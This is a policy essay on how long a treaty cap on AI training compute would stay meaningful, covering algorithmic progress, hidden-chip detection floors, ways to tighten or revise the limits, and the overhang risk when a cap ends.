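The table allows one year for the training run. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* reports that frontier training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach about nine months by around 2027. It estimates that runs longer than that are not worthwhile. Allowing more time helps more when algorithms improve more slowly. At the quarter rate, an owner limited to 16 H100-equivalents who allowed three years instead of one could start four years earlier and finish two years earlier. At the full rate, the same owner would start one year earlier but finish a year later.

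### When small budgets come close

An owner may not have to close the whole gap. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will approach the frontier even if they never match its computing power, because each further increase in computation improves a model less. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a run with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. A model's loss, its error in predicting text, depends on training compute C, adjusted for better algorithms:

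loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of training removes the 1.7. Both developers' models approach it, so the difference between them eventually shrinks, although the difference in computation keeps growing. If s is the yearly growth factor for the richer developer's spending, the difference in loss peaks after

years = ln[ln(h × r × s) ÷ ln(h × r)] ÷ (0.155 × ln s)

With these growth rates, the difference peaks after about 3.3 years. If $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP at the start, the difference is 0.20 at the peak, 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The timing is uncertain, since the peak comes after about ten years under an older estimate of how loss falls with computation.

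Under a cap, frontier training runs stop growing, so the small developer catches up in computation as well. At these rates of progress, a 1,000-fold gap closes in about five years, as the table shows. On the same loss curve, an owner still tenfold short of Grok 4 has closed nearly 80% of the difference in loss. At the quarter rate, an owner held to 16 H100-equivalents would reach that point in 17 years and fully match Grok 4 in 25.

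It is less clear whether a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues point out that few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model could learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss. A small advantage can also decide a contest between two systems. The loss curve describes models that imitate human text, but developers increasingly train on problems and data that other models generate.

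The evidence from real models is mixed. Models that are cheap to run have nearly caught up with the best on a test of academic knowledge. But when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to hold steady or even grow. Because a cap restricts training, the second comparison is more relevant, but it relies on poor data.

They conclude that limits on total computation may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from spreading, and that governments may also have to regulate data and algorithms. Until small developers catch up, there may be a "governance window" in which a few organisations are far ahead and rules can target them. The model doesn't include restrictions on research, so it describes how capabilities would spread without them. A treaty that slowed algorithmic progress would lengthen this window.

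### When the hardware becomes too small to find

With 2025 methods, a one-year training run that matches Grok 4 takes about 16,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection floor, the smallest set of chips inspectors can reliably find, near 10,000 if nobody is trying to hide them. The run therefore starts at only 1.6 times the floor.

The floor depends mostly on cooling. A building with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a site of only 2,000 square metres. A building with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test on satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

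The next table shows how long it takes until the hardware needed to match Grok 4 shrinks to each size. In the last column, hidden chips also become 25% more energy-efficient each year, so the same computing power needs less electricity and cooling.

| Size of the site | Full rate | Quarter rate | Quarter rate, more efficient chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts (10,000 H100s) | 5 months | 1.7 years | 11 months |
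| 1 megawatt (1,000 H100s) | 2.5 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 0.1 megawatts (100 H100s) | 4.6 years | 18 years | 10 years |
| MIRI's cluster limit (16 H100-equivalents) | 6.3 years | 25 years | 25 years |

More efficient chips make no difference in the last row because the cluster limit is measured in computing power, not electricity. Without algorithmic progress, the run would always need 16,000 H100-equivalents, though more efficient chips would still make that much computing power easier to hide.

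Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about detection. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be detected, and expect serious difficulty only below 100. At the quarter rate, lowering the detection floor from 10,000 chips to 100 would add almost 17 years to a cap's life, so better detection could extend it more than slower chips would.

Deliberate concealment could shorten the time a cap stays meaningful. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though the larger size would be hard to conceal. They use production figures to set a rough upper bound of about a million hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken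 between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In about six days, a million H100-equivalents in one cluster could match the compute used to train Grok 4.

The floor may be lower than 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten took that figure from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Informants and sales records can also reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, although a smaller site has fewer employees who might talk.

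Inspectors may also have to find hidden chips only once. If they track every new chip from the factory, a secret project has only the chips it hid when the treaty began, and those wear out. The last column of the table would then not apply, because nobody could replace hidden chips with more efficient ones. The treaty's first few months therefore matter a lot. Scher and colleagues considered registering the largest data centres within ten days and smaller ones in stages, but noted that a staged process might give states more chances to hide chips. Tracking AI chips also does not help against a secret project that uses a warehouse of gaming cards.

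### Tightening the limits

A treaty body can respond to better methods by lowering the training cap. To keep the permitted level of capability constant, it would have to cut MIRI's cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP after 8.4 years at the quarter rate, or after 2.1 years at the full rate. After twice that time, the cap would be 10^22, where monitoring now begins. At that level, developers of medical or scientific models would need more exemptions, and a group with sixteen H100s could break the law in a week. Lowering the cap costs little to administer and doesn't intrude on anyone's home, but it doesn't make an illegal run harder.

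Lowering the cluster limit makes a training run harder. Cutting the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 doubles the length of a run, which offsets two and a half years of progress at the quarter rate or about eight months at the full rate. Cutting it to one would offset ten years at the quarter rate or two and a half years at the full rate.

The difficulty is the number of places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Even a 0.1-megawatt data centre could hold about 100 H100s, far above the present limit. To find smaller clusters, inspectors would have to search among millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers. They would need much wider access to sales records and private premises, and most of the people they checked would have done nothing wrong.

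Owners could keep using their chips if they moved them to a monitored data centre and connected remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since many companies already rent computing this way. But a university would lose some control over its equipment and would have to trust the data centre with its data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes starting before any treaty, by limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent instead, which would leave fewer small clusters to find later.

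Covering more kinds of device is the most intrusive option. Barnett suggests a stricter memory limit for unmonitored clusters as one response to pooled training. Internet providers could also look for the traffic that machines produce when they train a model together, though skilled operators might disguise it. Providers would have to analyse the connections of people who have nothing to do with AI.

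Scher and colleagues reject monitoring home computers, which limits how far a treaty like theirs can be tightened. A gaming card with a third of an H100's speed would need about 48,000 years to match Grok 4's training run using 2025 methods. If cards improved 25% a year, a single card could match that run in a year after about 8 years of algorithmic progress at the full rate, or 22 at the quarter rate. The card's small memory would probably delay this, but Barnett expects limits on computing to become unworkable around the time it happens.

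### When to revise

MIRI's draft treaty includes a procedure for revising its limits. A technical body could test models from approved runs to learn what developers can now achieve with a given amount of computation. It would also watch for new ways of using old models, since a better prompting method can improve a model's performance without any training. The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years, though the draft acknowledges that the interval may have to be shorter.

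At the full rate, three years of progress make a fixed cap 27 times looser, which is far too much to leave uncorrected until the next conference. At the quarter rate, the cap becomes 2.3 times looser, and reviewing it every three years would probably be enough. The technical body's director can make emergency changes, but they lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, so either the United States or China could block a stricter limit by withholding consent.

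A revision should begin early enough to finish before the margin runs out. If governments need three years to agree and carry out a change, they should start while a dangerous run still needs at least 27 times as much hardware as the detection floor at the full rate, or 2.3 times at the quarter rate. With a floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents, that means 270,000 or 23,000, and a run like Grok 4's already needs less than either amount.

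Several developments should trigger a review before the next scheduled one. The clearest would be an approved run that reached a known level of capability with much less computation than that level required a year earlier, because it would suggest that the research restrictions were failing. Others are a gaming card that passes one H100-equivalent, a pooled run above the monitoring threshold, and an informant's report of a cluster that inspectors should have found. Most of these concern hardware, which is easy to measure. Officials could therefore neglect what people can do with the hardware, which is harder to measure, as American officials did under the export controls.

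### The case for acting early

Barnett doubts that any such signal would arrive in time. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett also ranks the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. A country that refuses inspections could later accept them, but governments would find it difficult to find chips they had lost track of. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

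One country could never prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and developers make many copies during training. A surviving copy might run on just a few chips, even if the model took 100,000 to train, so governments would have to control every small cluster able to run it.

Starting the treaty early would delay the matching date. Suppose research restrictions would cut algorithmic progress to a quarter of its current rate, and owners may hold at most 16 H100-equivalents. Each year governments wait, methods improve as much as they would in four years under the treaty, so the matching date moves three years closer. Waiting five years would bring it from 25 years away to 10, counting from today.

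But the uncertainty Barnett describes also makes it hard to persuade anyone. Governments would be accepting definite losses to avoid a danger that nobody can measure, and they would have little basis for deciding when to relax a policy adopted before there was evidence of danger. Barnett's immediate proposals are easier to defend because they are more modest than a cap. They include locating existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing in few places and developing ways to monitor data centres. A government could do all of this and later decide that it did not need a treaty.

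### How much delay is enough

A common objection to a cap is that it only delays dangerous AI. If algorithms keep improving at the full rate, the delay is about five or six years on the Grok 4 yardstick. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. Barnett is more pessimistic about a cap on its own and thinks holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

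Scher and colleagues want restrictions to last until researchers have built a record over several years of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments would also need protection against misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop more capable systems. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. The 25 years in the table would fit that plan only if research restrictions worked for the whole period and owners kept to the cluster limit.

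Nobody can say whether 25 years would be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some researchers hope for a much shorter pause in which AI systems do most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may be too poorly controlled for anyone to trust their work. But a long halt would limit safety researchers to older models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that time is most valuable when models are close to dangerous, because researchers then have better systems to study and a clearer idea of the threat. If so, researchers may learn less in ten years at a low cap than in ten years at a higher one, though the higher cap would carry more risk.

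A treaty could also end before the research is finished. The draft has no expiry date, but any country may leave with a year's notice, after giving up or disabling its large clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### What happens when a cap ends

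If a cap ended suddenly, companies could use everything that had accumulated in the meantime. AI Impacts calls this potential for a rapid jump an overhang, and measures it by how far companies could scale up training once allowed. An overhang causes harm only if someone lifts or evades the cap abruptly and companies can then return to where they would have been without it. If they resumed scaling at the old rate instead, a ten-year cap would delay their progress by ten years.

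AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere in between. Companies learn from each training run how to manage the next, so a very large run would go worse without smaller ones before it. AI products also bring in money, staff and data that speed up later work, and a cap would reduce all of these.

The growth rates give a rough size for the jump. If hardware improved 25% a year for ten years, the same budget would buy 9 times as much computation as in the largest run before the freeze. If methods improved at a quarter of their earlier rate, they would make each operation 16 times as effective, for a combined gain of about 145-fold. Before the freeze, training compute grew 5-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, so the frontier would have advanced that far in less than two years. Even an immediate jump would therefore recover only about two of the ten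 years, unless companies also spent more.

But those two years of progress would arrive all at once, perhaps at the most dangerous stage. A low cap makes the jump larger compared with what people are used to. Under MIRI's draft, Grok 4's training run is 500 times the cap from the first day, while the data centres that could repeat it stay open to run existing models.

After a cap ended, companies might not have to build much before using more computing capacity, because much of the hardware would already exist. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and the leading developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. They could rent or buy capacity from other owners instead of waiting for new clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100s usually takes one to two years to build, according to Epoch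 AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, although xAI finished one in 122 days. A treaty that also limited chip production would leave less capacity for them to rent or buy.

There is little historical evidence for a full catch-up. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed. He found no clear example. The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it while aircraft engines kept improving, and private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and rapid progress followed, but Heninger notes that the record never quite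 returned to its earlier trend before progress stopped again.

A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be held back by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record. It also means the overhang depends partly on the treaty, because a treaty that slowed chip development would make it smaller. The overhang would also be smaller if growth in training compute would have slowed without a cap. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029 than it does now.

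AI Impacts advises governments to plan what will follow a cap before they adopt one. It prefers a cap that rises gradually, or safety audits of large runs, over a cap that simply ends. If MIRI's cap tripled every year, it would reach the size of Grok 4's training run in less than six years, and inspectors could test the models at each size before allowing larger ones.
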